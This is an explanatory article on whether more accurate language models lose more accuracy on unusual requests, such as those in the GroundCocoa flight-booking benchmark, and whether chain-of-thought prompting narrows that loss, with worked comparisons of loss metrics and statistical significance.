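# Do stronger language models lose more accuracy on unusual requests, and does chain-of-thought prompting reduce the loss?

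## Unusual requests, worked examples and four ways to measure a loss of accuracy

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on huge amounts of writing, in which common questions appear in many versions and rare ones hardly at all. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. If most of the questions are ordinary, this percentage doesn't measure how well the model handles unusual requests.

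*GroundCocoa* (Kohli, Kumar and Sun, 2024) tests this with flight booking. Each question gives a traveller's request and five flights, and the model has to pick the only flight that fits. One ordinary request asks, among other things, for a fare of $4,500 or less, and for first class if any layover is shorter than two hours. One unusual request asks for a flight that arrives by 7:45 in the evening and has above-average carbon emissions. Other unusual travellers want at least two layovers, or a ticket that costs more than some minimum. Each of these requests still has a correct answer that a patient reader could find.

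The experiment led to two claims. Better models lost more accuracy than weaker ones when the request was unusual, and the loss was smaller when the prompt (the text that the user gives the model) contained a similar problem solved step by step. Here, a "better" or "stronger" model is one with higher accuracy on the ordinary version of the same test, whether or not it is larger or newer. Such a model can lose more accuracy and still do better on the unusual requests. For example, a model that falls from 60% to 48% loses 12 points and one that falls from 28% to 24% loses only 4, but the first still gets twice as many unusual requests right.

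### Four kinds of unconventional query

An unusual request is well-formed and has a correct answer, but it differs from most of what is in a model's training data. Unusual requests are easy to confuse with harder ones, which require more steps or more knowledge from anyone who answers them. An unusual request may require no more of either than a similar ordinary one.

In the flight test, a request is unusual because of what the traveller wants. Travellers seldom ask for "at least two layovers", although it requires the same comparison of two numbers as "at most two layovers". Kohli and colleagues varied difficulty separately, by combining more attributes of the flight, from two up to six, and making them depend on one another through if-then conditions. They picked the unusual wishes by judgement and concede that the line between usual and unusual is partly subjective.

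Unusual wording changes how a request is phrased but not what it asks for. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rewrote exam questions in two ways, by substituting synonyms and by reordering sentences. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right option is "Hierarchy of needs". In the synonym version, the right option becomes "Ladder of necessities". The reordered version keeps almost the same words but puts the idea first and Maslow last. Reordering doesn't change what a student needs to know, but the synonyms might. "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of a theory, and a student who had only memorised the name would struggle to recognise "Ladder of necessities" too, so some of the accuracy lost on synonyms may be due to the questions being harder.

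A question can also have a normal wish and normal wording but contain something irrelevant. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made some school arithmetic problems harder and added irrelevant remarks to others. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The harder versions add a rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the cost of an hour to $24, and then a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings it to $18. Each addition requires another step of arithmetic. In a second problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The remark about size requires no extra step and the answer is still 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185.

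The remaining tasks have a familiar answer that is wrong. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected several through a public contest. In one set, a prompt tells the model to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". In another, a prompt redefines π as 462 and the model must give its first digit. Crowd workers agreed with the official answer on every example they checked from these two sets, so the tasks are not hard for people.

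Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, separated oddity from difficulty more directly. They took 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the solver only has to count days. People got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles right, while nine language models got 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered ones. If the changes had merely made the riddles harder, both groups should have done worse, but people did better. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also found that every model did much better on well-known puzzles than on "unpuzzles", altered versions whose answers are meant to be obvious.

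### Prompts with and without reasoning

The second claim is about what goes into the prompt. In direct prompting the user asks for the answer, gives no examples and does not request any reasoning. A worked example is a solved question that the user puts in the prompt ahead of the real one. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, either because the worked examples contain reasoning or because an instruction asks for it. Researchers call the second version zero-shot, meaning that it uses no examples. The same small question looks like this in each form:

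| Form | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Direct | A flight leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 50 minutes. When does it land? |
| Worked example, answer only | A flight leaves at 7:15 and takes 1 hour 50 minutes. When does it land? At 9:05. A flight leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 50 minutes. When does it land? |
| Chain of thought, by example | A flight leaves at 7:15 and takes 1 hour 50 minutes. When does it land? One hour after 7:15 is 8:15, and 50 minutes after that is 9:05. At 9:05. A flight leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 50 minutes. When does it land? |
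| Chain of thought, by instruction | A flight leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 50 minutes. When does it land? Let's think step by step. |

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the example-based form in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They typically put eight worked examples with reasoning in the prompt. The largest models of the time improved greatly on school arithmetic, while small ones did not improve. To find out which part of the method mattered, they also had the model print a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or give the reasoning after the answer. In both cases, accuracy stayed about the same as without any reasoning, so the model apparently has to write real reasoning steps before it answers.

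The zero-shot form of chain-of-thought prompting followed within months. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested all four kinds of prompt on one OpenAI model, using a set of multi-step arithmetic problems called MultiArith. The model answered 17.7% of the problems correctly with direct prompting, 33.8% with eight worked examples without reasoning, 78.7% with an instruction to think step by step and no examples, and 93.0% with eight examples that included reasoning. For that model, reasoning raised accuracy far more than examples did, though examples still added 14 points when reasoning was included.

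Those were ordinary problems, however. When a request is unusual, a worked example can also show the model that such wishes occur and should be taken literally. The worked example in the flight-booking test contained two unusual wishes, a fare of at least $1,800 and above-average emissions. A smaller loss of accuracy could therefore come from the reasoning or from seeing unusual wishes in the example. Example coverage, meaning whether the worked examples contain the same kind of oddity as the question, needs as much attention as the reasoning.

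Reasoning models, including early ones such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, complicate the comparison further because they write out their reasoning without being prompted (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*). A direct prompt no longer gets a direct answer from them unless the experimenter switches the reasoning off. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine of their models without an extended-reasoning mode, so their figures describe current models answering roughly as older models did.

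### Four measures of the same loss

If p₁ is a model's accuracy on ordinary requests and p₂ is its accuracy on unusual ones, the simplest measure of the loss is the decline in percentage points, p₁ − p₂. Unlike the other measures, it has a practical meaning, since a decline of 12 points means 12 more failures in every 100 requests.

But models start from different heights. *PromptRobust*, a study of deliberately disturbed prompts, introduced the performance drop rate for this reason, on the ground that absolute drops may not compare meaningfully across models with different baselines. *PromptRobust* (2023) thus measures the share of accuracy lost:

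(p₁ − p₂) / p₁

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, object that this measure treats losses and gains unequally. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a loss of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a gain of 700%. The measure is also undefined when the original score is zero and the new one is not, which can easily happen when researchers compute it question by question.

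Multiple-choice tests have a further problem that neither measure touches, because part of every score is luck. Let c be the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would give: 0.2 with five options. If a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the guessing correction:

k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A model that only guesses gets zero, and a perfect one gets 1. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, use this formula on exam questions under the name of Cohen's kappa, and *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual art, uses it as chance-adjusted accuracy. It is an idealisation, since a model that can rule out two of five options is guessing among three. The share lost above chance is the fall in k divided by the k that the model started with. The factor 1 − c cancels, which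 leaves:

(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − c)

A model that guesses among five flights is right about 20% of the time, whether the request is ordinary or unusual. A model that scores 22% on ordinary requests can lose only about two points before it does no better than guessing, so a small decline in its accuracy is not evidence of robustness.

The last measure is the log-odds decline, which is the drop in ln(k / (1 − k)) from ordinary to unconventional queries, where k is a model's score after the guessing correction. On this scale, a difference of a few points counts for more near 0% or 100% than in the middle. Logistic regression uses the same scale. Fascendini and colleagues fitted such a regression to their riddles, which have no answer options and so need no correction. They found a gap of 2.37, which means the odds of a correct answer were roughly eleven times higher on the original riddles. The two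 average accuracies alone would give a gap of 1.70, but the regression also allows for differences between riddles and between models.

On a test with five options, the corrected scores of the two invented models from the start of this section fall from 0.10 to 0.05 for the weaker model and from 0.50 to 0.35 for the stronger one.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Lost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary queries | 28% | 60% | |
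| Accuracy, unconventional queries | 24% | 48% | |
| Decline | 4 points | 12 points | stronger |
| Share of accuracy lost | 14.3% | 20.0% | stronger |
| Share lost above chance | 50% | 30% | weaker |
| Log-odds decline | 0.75 | 0.62 | weaker |

Both verdicts are valid, for different purposes. Someone who runs a booking service and wants to know how many extra complaints to expect should count the points lost. Testing whether stronger models depend more on requests being usual requires first subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, because the weaker model scored only eight points above that level and lost half of them.

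The two corrected measures can also disagree. If a third model's accuracy falls from 96% to 92%, it loses only about 5% of its accuracy above chance, but its log-odds fall by 0.75, the same as the weakest model's. Its odds of knowing the answer drop from 19:1 to 9:1, and the weakest model's drop from 1:9 to 1:19.

Real results show the same reversal. Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the correct option in each exam question with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. On the English version of MMLU, a benchmark with four options per question, Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 40% to 29% and the much stronger GPT-4o fell from 84% to 58%. GPT-4o lost more in points (26 against 11) and slightly more as a share of its accuracy (31% against 27.5%). But Llama lost 73% of its accuracy above chance, and GPT-4o lost 44%. The declines in log-odds were 1.49 for Llama and 1.55 for GPT-4o.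 That difference is too small to rank the models, because Llama ended only four points above guessing and the rounding of its published accuracy could reverse the order.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues would not endorse the third comparison, the share of above-chance accuracy lost. They compute percentage losses only on raw accuracy because the corrected scale does not start at zero. The share lost above chance makes sense as long as guessing is the floor, but a model can score below chance. In the same experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 66% to 9%, possibly because "none of the others" is rarely the right option in real exams. Its share lost above chance is 139%, and its log-odds decline is undefined because the corrected score is negative. For such cases, Ackerman and colleagues offer Cohen's h, the difference between the two values of 2·arcsin(√p). Like log-odds, it stretches the ends of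 the scale. It is defined for every accuracy from 0 to 1, but it does not correct for guessing.

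## The flight-booking test: which models lost accuracy on unusual wishes

The claim that better models lose more accuracy on unusual requests comes from one paragraph of the GroundCocoa paper. Most models did worse on such requests, and the effect was "more noticeable on better performing models such as GPT-4 Turbo". The paper's first version, *Cleared for Takeoff?* (Kohli and Sun, 2024), tested seven models. Kohli and colleagues added two more for the final version, published in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, but hardly changed the paragraph.

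The flight-booking test was designed mainly to measure whether models can follow several if-then conditions at once. Unusual wishes were a secondary feature, and the design does not control for other differences between usual and unusual requests.

### How the questions were made

To collect real flights for the test, a program randomly picked two of the world's 50 busiest airports, searched Google Flights for a fixed date and saved a few results in economy, business and first class. Each record includes the airline, price, times, layovers and carbon emissions compared with the average for the route. One record is for a first-class British Airways flight from Mexico City to Paris for $11,701, with a layover of an hour and three quarters in London and emissions 18% below average.

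The requests started as logic. For each one, the program picked between two and six of eleven flight attributes and treated each as a statement that could be true or false. Two attributes, A and B, allow four combinations of true and false. The program marked two of the combinations as acceptable (or three, in some of the four-attribute requests), and a piece of algebra software called SymPy turned the list into a short formula. If the acceptable combinations are "A without B" and "B without A", the formula is:

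(A or B) and (not A or not B)

All the formulas have this shape, with "or" inside each bracket and "and" between brackets. More brackets mean more things to check at once. The if-then conditions come from the "or", because "not A or not B" means the same as "if A, then not B".

Next, the program replaced the letters with actual conditions. It drew a new condition each time an attribute appeared, so if A is the number of layovers, it can become "more than one layover" in the first bracket and "non-stop" in the second. If B is the ticket class, it can become "economy" and then "first class". The request is now:

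(more than one layover or economy) and (not non-stop or not first class)

Templates turned this into stiff English. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote each bracketed part and then the whole request to sound natural. The researchers checked every request against its conditions and corrected it where necessary. In one published request that fits this formula, the traveller wants either multiple layovers or economy class and, if the flight is non-stop, would rather not fly first class.

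Finally, the program matched the request with flights on the route. Each question contains one flight that meets the request and four that do not. These five flights are invented, but they follow the same rule:

| Flight | Layovers | Class | More than one layover, or economy? | If non-stop, not first class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | First | no | no |
| B | 1 | Business | no | yes |
| C | 2 | First | yes | yes |
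| D | 0 | Business | no | yes |
| E | 1 | First | no | yes |

Only flight C passes both checks. Most business travellers would prefer D, which has no stops, so a model that relied on what travellers usually want might choose it. In the real test, each flight comes with its full record, so the model also has to find the two relevant facts among many irrelevant ones.

Kohli and colleagues made 4,849 test questions from 728 distinct requests by matching the same requests with different sets of five flights.

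### Which requests count as atypical

The test labels a request atypical if it includes at least one of three conditions:

- carbon emissions above the average for the route
- a price above some minimum
- more than some minimum number of layovers

All other requests are "regular". The request for multiple layovers or economy class is therefore atypical, even though an economy flight with no layovers would satisfy it.

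About 60% of the questions must be regular and the rest atypical. The paper does not give this split, but it follows from GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy, which was 64.66% on regular questions, 58.81% on atypical ones and 62.34% overall. The overall figure is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of questions in each group. The best fit is 2,926 regular questions and 1,923 atypical ones.

The regular group also includes some strange wishes. One of the printed requests asks for all layovers to be in Bangkok and to last at least five and a half hours. Hardly anyone wants that, but it counts as regular because layover places and times are not on the list of three. The template condition that the journey take more than 22 hours and 30 minutes also counts as regular. Kohli and colleagues concede that their division is partly subjective and point out that it misses odd combinations of ordinary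 conditions, such as wanting below-average emissions only if the flight leaves after 7 pm.

If odd wishes do lower accuracy, then the odd wishes in the regular group lower the baseline score, and the measured declines are too small. A more serious problem is that nobody counted how often any of these wishes appears in the models' training data. Kohli and colleagues conclude that the models have a training bias towards typical needs. That is a reasonable guess about why accuracy fell, but the experiment didn't test it.

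### The results for nine models

The nine models came from four companies: GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, Gemini Pro from Google, two models from Mistral, and five Llama models from Meta. A number followed by B gives a model's size in billions of parameters, the values learned in training. All results here are for direct prompting.

| Model | Regular | Atypical | Decline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.66% | 58.81% | 5.85 |
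| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.57% | 55.64% | 3.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45.79% | 42.48% | 3.31 |
| Gemini Pro | 42.79% | 40.46% | 2.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.66% | 35.25% | −1.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.70% | 26.10% | −0.40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24.13% | 21.63% | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.33% | 16.06% | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.56% | 14.66% | −0.10 |

The bottom four models are of little use for testing the claim, because they had almost no accuracy to lose beyond the 20% expected from guessing. The two smallest Llama 2 models scored below 20%, and the gap is far too large to be chance over 4,849 questions. They may often have failed to name an option in the required form, but the paper does not explain their low scores.

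Among the remaining five models, each model lost more points than every model with lower regular accuracy. If the declines were in random order, they would match the accuracy ranking only once in 120 times. But the five results are not independent, because all the models answered the same questions. If the atypical questions happened to be harder for some other reason, every capable model would have lost accuracy on them.

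The two Llama 3.1 models provide a modest check on Kohli and Sun's claim that stronger models lose more accuracy, because they were tested only after the claim was made. The 70B model had the second-highest accuracy and the second-largest decline, consistent with the claim. The 8B model was much weaker, and its accuracy did not decline. In each of the three families with more than one model (Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), the largest model lost the most points, but the smaller models' accuracy was also closer to what guessing would give.

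### After subtracting the guesses

Kohli and colleagues report only accuracies. The two corrected measures, the share lost above chance and the log-odds decline, follow from their percentages with c = 0.2. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share lost above chance is

(64.66 − 58.81) / (64.66 − 20) = 5.85 / 44.66 = 13.1%

To get the log-odds decline, the guessing correction first turns 64.66% into 0.558 and 58.81% into 0.485. The log-odds of these are 0.234 and −0.060, so the decline is 0.29. The same steps for the other models give:

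| Model | Decline (points) | Share lost above chance | Log-odds decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.85 | 13.1% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.93 | 9.9% | 0.20 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.31 | 12.8% | 0.20 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.33 | 10.2% | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.59 | −11.6% | −0.13 |

GPT-4 Turbo lost two and a half times as many points as Gemini Pro. As a share of accuracy above chance, GPT-4 Turbo's loss was only 1.3 times Gemini Pro's, and the losses of the four strongest models no longer follow the order of their accuracy, because Mixtral lost a larger share than the more accurate Llama 3.1 70B. On the log-odds scale, the losses follow that order again, with Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral practically tied.

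If the top four models had each lost 11.6% of their accuracy above chance, the share that best fits all four, their accuracy would have fallen by 5.2 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 4.6 for Llama 3.1 70B, 3.0 for Mixtral and 2.6 for Gemini Pro. Each of these figures is within 0.7 points of the actual decline. So the better models among these four may have lost more points only because they had more correct answers to lose.

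Llama 3.1 8B fits less well. At the same rate it would have lost 1.6 points, but it gained 1.6. It scored nearly 14 points above chance on regular questions, so its accuracy had room to fall. This makes it the best evidence in the test that unusual wishes really do affect weaker models less, and that these models aren't just too close to chance for a loss to show.

Llama 2 70B is the opposite case. It lost 61% of its accuracy above chance and 0.96 in log-odds, more than any other model on both measures. This is poor evidence that weaker models lose more, because the model scored only 4.1 points above chance on regular questions and 1.6 on atypical ones, and a one-point difference in either score would change the result a lot.

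### How much could be luck

A different set of flight requests would have given somewhat different accuracies. The standard error estimates how much a result typically varies for this reason. For a decline measured on two separate groups of questions, n₁ regular and n₂ atypical, it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With 2,926 and 1,923 questions, the standard error is 1.43 points for GPT-4 Turbo and about the same for the next three models. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. GPT-4 Turbo's decline is 4.1 standard errors from zero, Llama 3.1 70B's is 2.7 and Mixtral's is 2.3. Gemini Pro's is only 1.6, so it could be due to chance even on this favourable calculation.

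The calculation is favourable because it wrongly treats the questions as independent. Each request appears in about seven questions on average, with different flights. If a model misreads "at least two layovers" once, it may well misread it every time it appears.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a method for such cases, the clustered standard error, which allows for similar results within a group of related questions. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, tried it on three benchmarks. The standard error grew by a factor of 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage; 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each school maths problem in ten languages; and 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage.

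The flight test falls between the first two in questions per group, so its factor may well fall between theirs too, though that also depends on how similar a model's results are within a group. GPT-4 Turbo's decline would stay significant with a factor of up to 2.1, compared with 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B and only 1.2 for Mixtral. GPT-4 Turbo's decline on the atypical questions was therefore probably not due to luck, but this is less clear for the other models.

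The claim, however, is that better models lose more accuracy, so testing it requires comparing the models' declines. GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.9 points more than Llama 3.1 70B. If the errors of the two declines were unrelated, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.0 points, and chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

Both models answered the same questions, and Miller recommends comparing models question by question in such cases. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and this comparison cancels out the shared variation in difficulty. Even so, a 1.9-point difference between the two declines would be significant only if the errors in the estimated declines had a correlation of at least about 0.77, before allowing for repeated requests. An exact answer requires each model's result on each question, not just the percentages, so *evalci* (2026), a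 software library for comparing models, takes a table of individual questions as input.

Comparisons between models that differ more in strength are more reliable. GPT-4 Turbo's decline and Llama 3.1 8B's slight gain differ by 7.4 points, or 3.7 standard errors. This difference would remain significant unless repeated requests inflated the standard error by a factor of 1.9. The data therefore support the conclusion that the best model lost more points than a much weaker one, but they are not enough to rank the models near the top.

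After correction for guessing, even the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro is too small to distinguish from chance. Their log-odds declines differ by 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.12 if the errors are unrelated.

### Atypical requests may also be more complicated

A request with six attributes has more chances to include one of the three atypical wishes than a request with two. Atypical requests are therefore likely to be more complicated on average, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

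The last column is a rough estimate, because Kohli and colleagues do not report how many atypical questions there are for each number of attributes. Three of the eleven attributes can produce an atypical wish (emissions, price and number of layovers). The estimate is based on the assumptions that the program picks attributes with equal probability and that each of these three, once picked, has an even chance of getting an atypical condition, such as "at least" instead of "at most". The other columns are from the paper or follow directly from it.

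| Attributes | Questions | Distinct requests | Questions per request | Atypical (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,511 | 124 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 3 | 1,083 | 136 | 8.0 | 37% |
| 4 | 1,433 | 246 | 5.8 | 47% |
| 5 | 451 | 121 | 3.7 | 55% |
| 6 | 371 | 101 | 3.7 | 63% |

Over the whole test, this gives 40% atypical questions, almost exactly the figure that the published accuracies imply. The agreement is encouraging but does not confirm each row. For example, an attribute that appears more than once in a formula has more than one chance of getting an atypical condition.

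If the estimate is roughly right, atypical questions involve 3.8 attributes on average and regular ones 3.2. About a quarter of atypical questions have five or six attributes, compared with an eighth of regular ones. Requests with more attributes are also longer, with average length more than doubling between two attributes and six.

An extra 0.6 of an attribute would explain GPT-4 Turbo's whole 5.85-point decline only if the model's accuracy fell by almost ten points with each extra attribute. That would be a very steep fall, nearly 40 points between two attributes and six. A fall of five points per attribute would still explain three points, about half of the decline.

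Kohli and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell as requests became more complicated. They measured complexity by the number of brackets in the formula, the size of the largest set of attributes linked through shared brackets, and the largest number of other attributes linked to any single one. They avoided simply counting attributes because, when the number of acceptable combinations is fixed, adding attributes can make a request less conditional. A six-attribute request, for example, may be mostly a plain list of demands. The extra 0.6 of an attribute could therefore have a smaller effect than a simple count suggests.

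They also found that GPT-4 Turbo made more mistakes when the correct flight met only about half of the individual conditions. They measured this by entropy, where p is the share of conditions that the flight meets:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Flight C in the invented example has two layovers and is in first class. It meets two of the four conditions, "more than one layover" and "not non-stop", and fails "economy" and "not first class". Its entropy is 1, the maximum, although it is the right answer. A two-stop economy flight would meet all four conditions and have an entropy of 0. Correct flights could have high entropy more or less often when wishes are atypical, but the paper does not compare typical and atypical wishes on this.

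The complexity problem weakens the claim because it would produce the same pattern across models. A model that is guessing does equally badly on simple and complicated requests, while a model that can solve the simple ones can lose accuracy as requests become more complicated. Better models could therefore still lose more points on the atypical group even if unusual wishes had no effect.

Kohli and colleagues' project page shows each request with its formula and conditions, so readers could directly compare atypical and regular requests of equal complexity. A better experiment would use matched pairs, as the altered riddles described earlier did. It would change a request for at least two layovers to one for at most two, keep all the other conditions the same, and pick new flights to fit. This would show whether the wish itself causes the loss in accuracy.

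### One domain and no newer results

Every question in the test is about flights. Kohli and colleagues are confident that the results apply elsewhere, since comparing times and prices is a general skill, but they say they have not tested this. Unlike real bookings, the questions are also multiple-choice, so a model can sometimes reach the right answer by eliminating the other four options. *COMPASS* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents use search tools to plan trips, criticises a 2024 flight-booking test, probably this one, because this format bypasses open-ended reasoning. By contrast, a booking agent that misunderstood "at least two layovers" might filter out every suitable flight before comparing any.

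Nobody appears to have published a comparison of regular and atypical requests for any model newer than Llama 3.1. The results therefore describe models from 2023 and 2024, which answered without long reasoning unless the prompt asked for it. Stronger models cannot keep losing more percentage points indefinitely, because a model that gets nearly all requests of both kinds right can have only a small gap between them. For example, a model that scored 95% on regular requests and had the same log-odds decline as GPT-4 Turbo would lose only about 1.6 points, less than Gemini Pro lost in 2024.

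## The flight-booking test: what a worked example with reasoning changed

The claim that a step-by-step example reduces the loss rests on results for five of the nine models. When Kohli and colleagues gave these models a prompt with such an example, the gap between regular and atypical requests narrowed in all five. It narrowed in some because they got better at atypical requests, and in others because they got worse at both kinds of request but more so at regular ones.

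### The example the models saw

Kohli and Sun first tried a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt called CoT-full. It places one solved question before the real one and explains whether each of the example's five flights fits the request. This made the prompt long, and the models often mixed up the example's request and flights with the real ones. So the researchers also made a shorter prompt, CoT-partial, whose example has only two flights, one right and one wrong. They tested Llama 2 70B only with CoT-partial because the model could not take in more than 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words).

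The paper prints the CoT-partial example in full. A traveller wants to fly from New Delhi to Amsterdam and sets six conditions involving six attributes of the flight, the most in any request in the test. One option is a first-class Emirates flight for $7,379. It leaves at 4:15 am, stops in Dubai for 105 minutes and arrives at 1:15 pm, with emissions 32% above average. The other is an economy Lufthansa flight for $979. It leaves at 2:50 am, stops in Frankfurt for 70 minutes and arrives at 10:35 am, with emissions 9% above average.

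| Condition | Emirates | Lufthansa |
|---|---|---|
| Every layover lasts at least an hour | yes | yes |
| Emissions are below average, or all layovers are in Atyrau and Dubai | yes | no |
| The flight arrives before noon, or does not leave between 7:45 and 10:45 pm | yes | yes |
| The flight leaves between 1:30 and 3:30 pm, or costs at least $1,800 | yes | no |
| The fare is under $1,600, or emissions are above average | yes | yes |
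| If the flight arrives before noon, it has no layover in Frankfurt | yes | no |

The worked example shows that a model should take unusual wishes literally, in this case a fare of at least $1,800 and above-average emissions. The Emirates flight leaves at the wrong time of day and costs more than $1,600, so it qualifies only because its fare and emissions are high enough. The Lufthansa flight fails the fourth condition because it is too cheap.

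The example leaves out only the third atypical wish, a minimum number of layovers. Its first condition is about how long layovers last, and nothing in the example depends on how many there are. The real question that the paper prints after the example is a request for multiple layovers or economy class, which is atypical because of the wish for multiple layovers.

The example's explanation also contains a mistake. The Lufthansa flight arrives before noon and stops in Frankfurt, so it breaks the last condition, but the explanation treats that condition as met because of the arrival time. The final answer is still right, since the flight fails two other conditions. Every question in the CoT-partial runs came with this explanation, and there is no corrected version to compare it with.

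The instruction before the real question is still to respond "with a single option", so only the example shows that the model should explain its reasoning first. The published percentages do not separate answers with reasoning from answers without it. "With chain of thought" therefore means here that the prompt demonstrated reasoning, though the models may sometimes have skipped it.

### A smaller decline in every comparison

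The next table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, with the share of above-chance accuracy lost in brackets. Both are calculated from the accuracies Kohli and colleagues published.

| Model | Direct | CoT-full | CoT-partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.85 (13.1%) | 3.56 (7.9%) | 2.15 (4.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.93 (9.9%) | 0.70 (1.8%) | 1.56 (3.9%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.31 (12.8%) | 1.73 (12.0%) | 1.53 (7.2%) |
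| Gemini Pro | 2.33 (10.2%) | 0.27 (1.3%) | 0.97 (6.5%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.50 (61%) | not run | 1.76 (31%) |

There are nine comparisons with direct prompting, and the decline shrank in all nine. The largest change was GPT-4 Turbo's with CoT-partial, from 5.85 points to 2.15. Miller gives a formula for the standard error of a difference between two results on the same questions, where r is the correlation between them:

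√( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

GPT-4 Turbo's two declines have standard errors of 1.43 and 1.39 points. Their errors are almost certainly correlated, because the same model answered the same questions both times. With no correlation, the change of 3.7 points would have a standard error of 2.0 and fall just short of significance, but a correlation of 0.1 is enough to make it significant. At a correlation of 0.5, it would stay significant unless repeated requests inflated the standard error by more than a third.

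The other eight changes are smaller, between 0.7 and 3.2 points, and most would not be convincing alone. All nine changes are in the same direction, which is stronger evidence, though weaker than nine separate experiments would provide, because all the models answered the same questions and saw an example with the same two unusual wishes.

None of the five declines that remained with CoT-partial is clearly different from zero, but this doesn't show that CoT-partial eliminated the loss in accuracy. For GPT-4 Turbo, the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the result) runs from a gain of 0.6 points to a decline of 4.9 points, and it would be wider if it accounted for repeated requests.

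The ranking of models by points lost also changed. With direct prompting, among the five models that scored well above chance, the more accurate a model was, the more points it lost. With CoT-full, Mixtral had the lowest accuracy of the four models tested but the second-largest decline, while Llama 3.1 70B, which was far more accurate, lost less than a point. With CoT-partial, the weakest model, Llama 2 70B, lost slightly more than Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4 Turbo still lost the most points under both CoT prompts, but the differences among the other models are small compared with their uncertainty, and these results alone would give little reason to conclude that better models lose more.

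### Better answers, or only a narrower gap

A decline can shrink because accuracy on atypical requests went up or because accuracy on regular requests went down. These are the changes in accuracy from direct prompting, in percentage points:

| Model and prompt | Regular | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, CoT-full | +0.41 | +2.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CoT-partial | +3.11 | +6.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, CoT-full | −1.20 | +2.03 |
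| Llama 3.1 70B, CoT-partial | +0.65 | +3.02 |
| Llama 2 70B, CoT-partial | +1.60 | +2.34 |
| Gemini Pro, CoT-full | −1.65 | +0.41 |
| Gemini Pro, CoT-partial | −7.97 | −6.61 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, CoT-full | −11.41 | −9.83 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, CoT-partial | −4.41 | −2.63 |

GPT-4 Turbo with CoT-partial is the clearest success. It improved on both regular and atypical requests, and gained more than twice as much on the atypical ones. Llama 3.1 70B improved on atypical requests with either prompt. With CoT-full, its accuracy dropped less between regular and atypical requests, but over a third of that reduction came from a lower score on regular requests.

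Mixtral got worse at both kinds of request with both prompts, so choosing its prompt to minimize the gap between them would lead to more failed bookings of both kinds. With CoT-full, its accuracy on regular requests fell from 46% to 34%, which left it far fewer correct answers to lose on unusual ones. Its decline nearly halved in points, but the share of above-chance accuracy lost hardly changed, from 12.8% to 12.0%. If that share had stayed the same, the decline would still have dropped from 3.31 points to 1.85, close to the 1.73 that Kohli and colleagues measured. Almost all of the improvement in Mixtral's gap therefore comes from its lower accuracy.

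The same calculation accounts for about 60% of the change in Gemini Pro's decline with CoT-partial. With CoT-full, Gemini Pro's accuracy was nearly the same as before and its decline almost vanished, but this apparent improvement is only about two points and could easily be due to chance.

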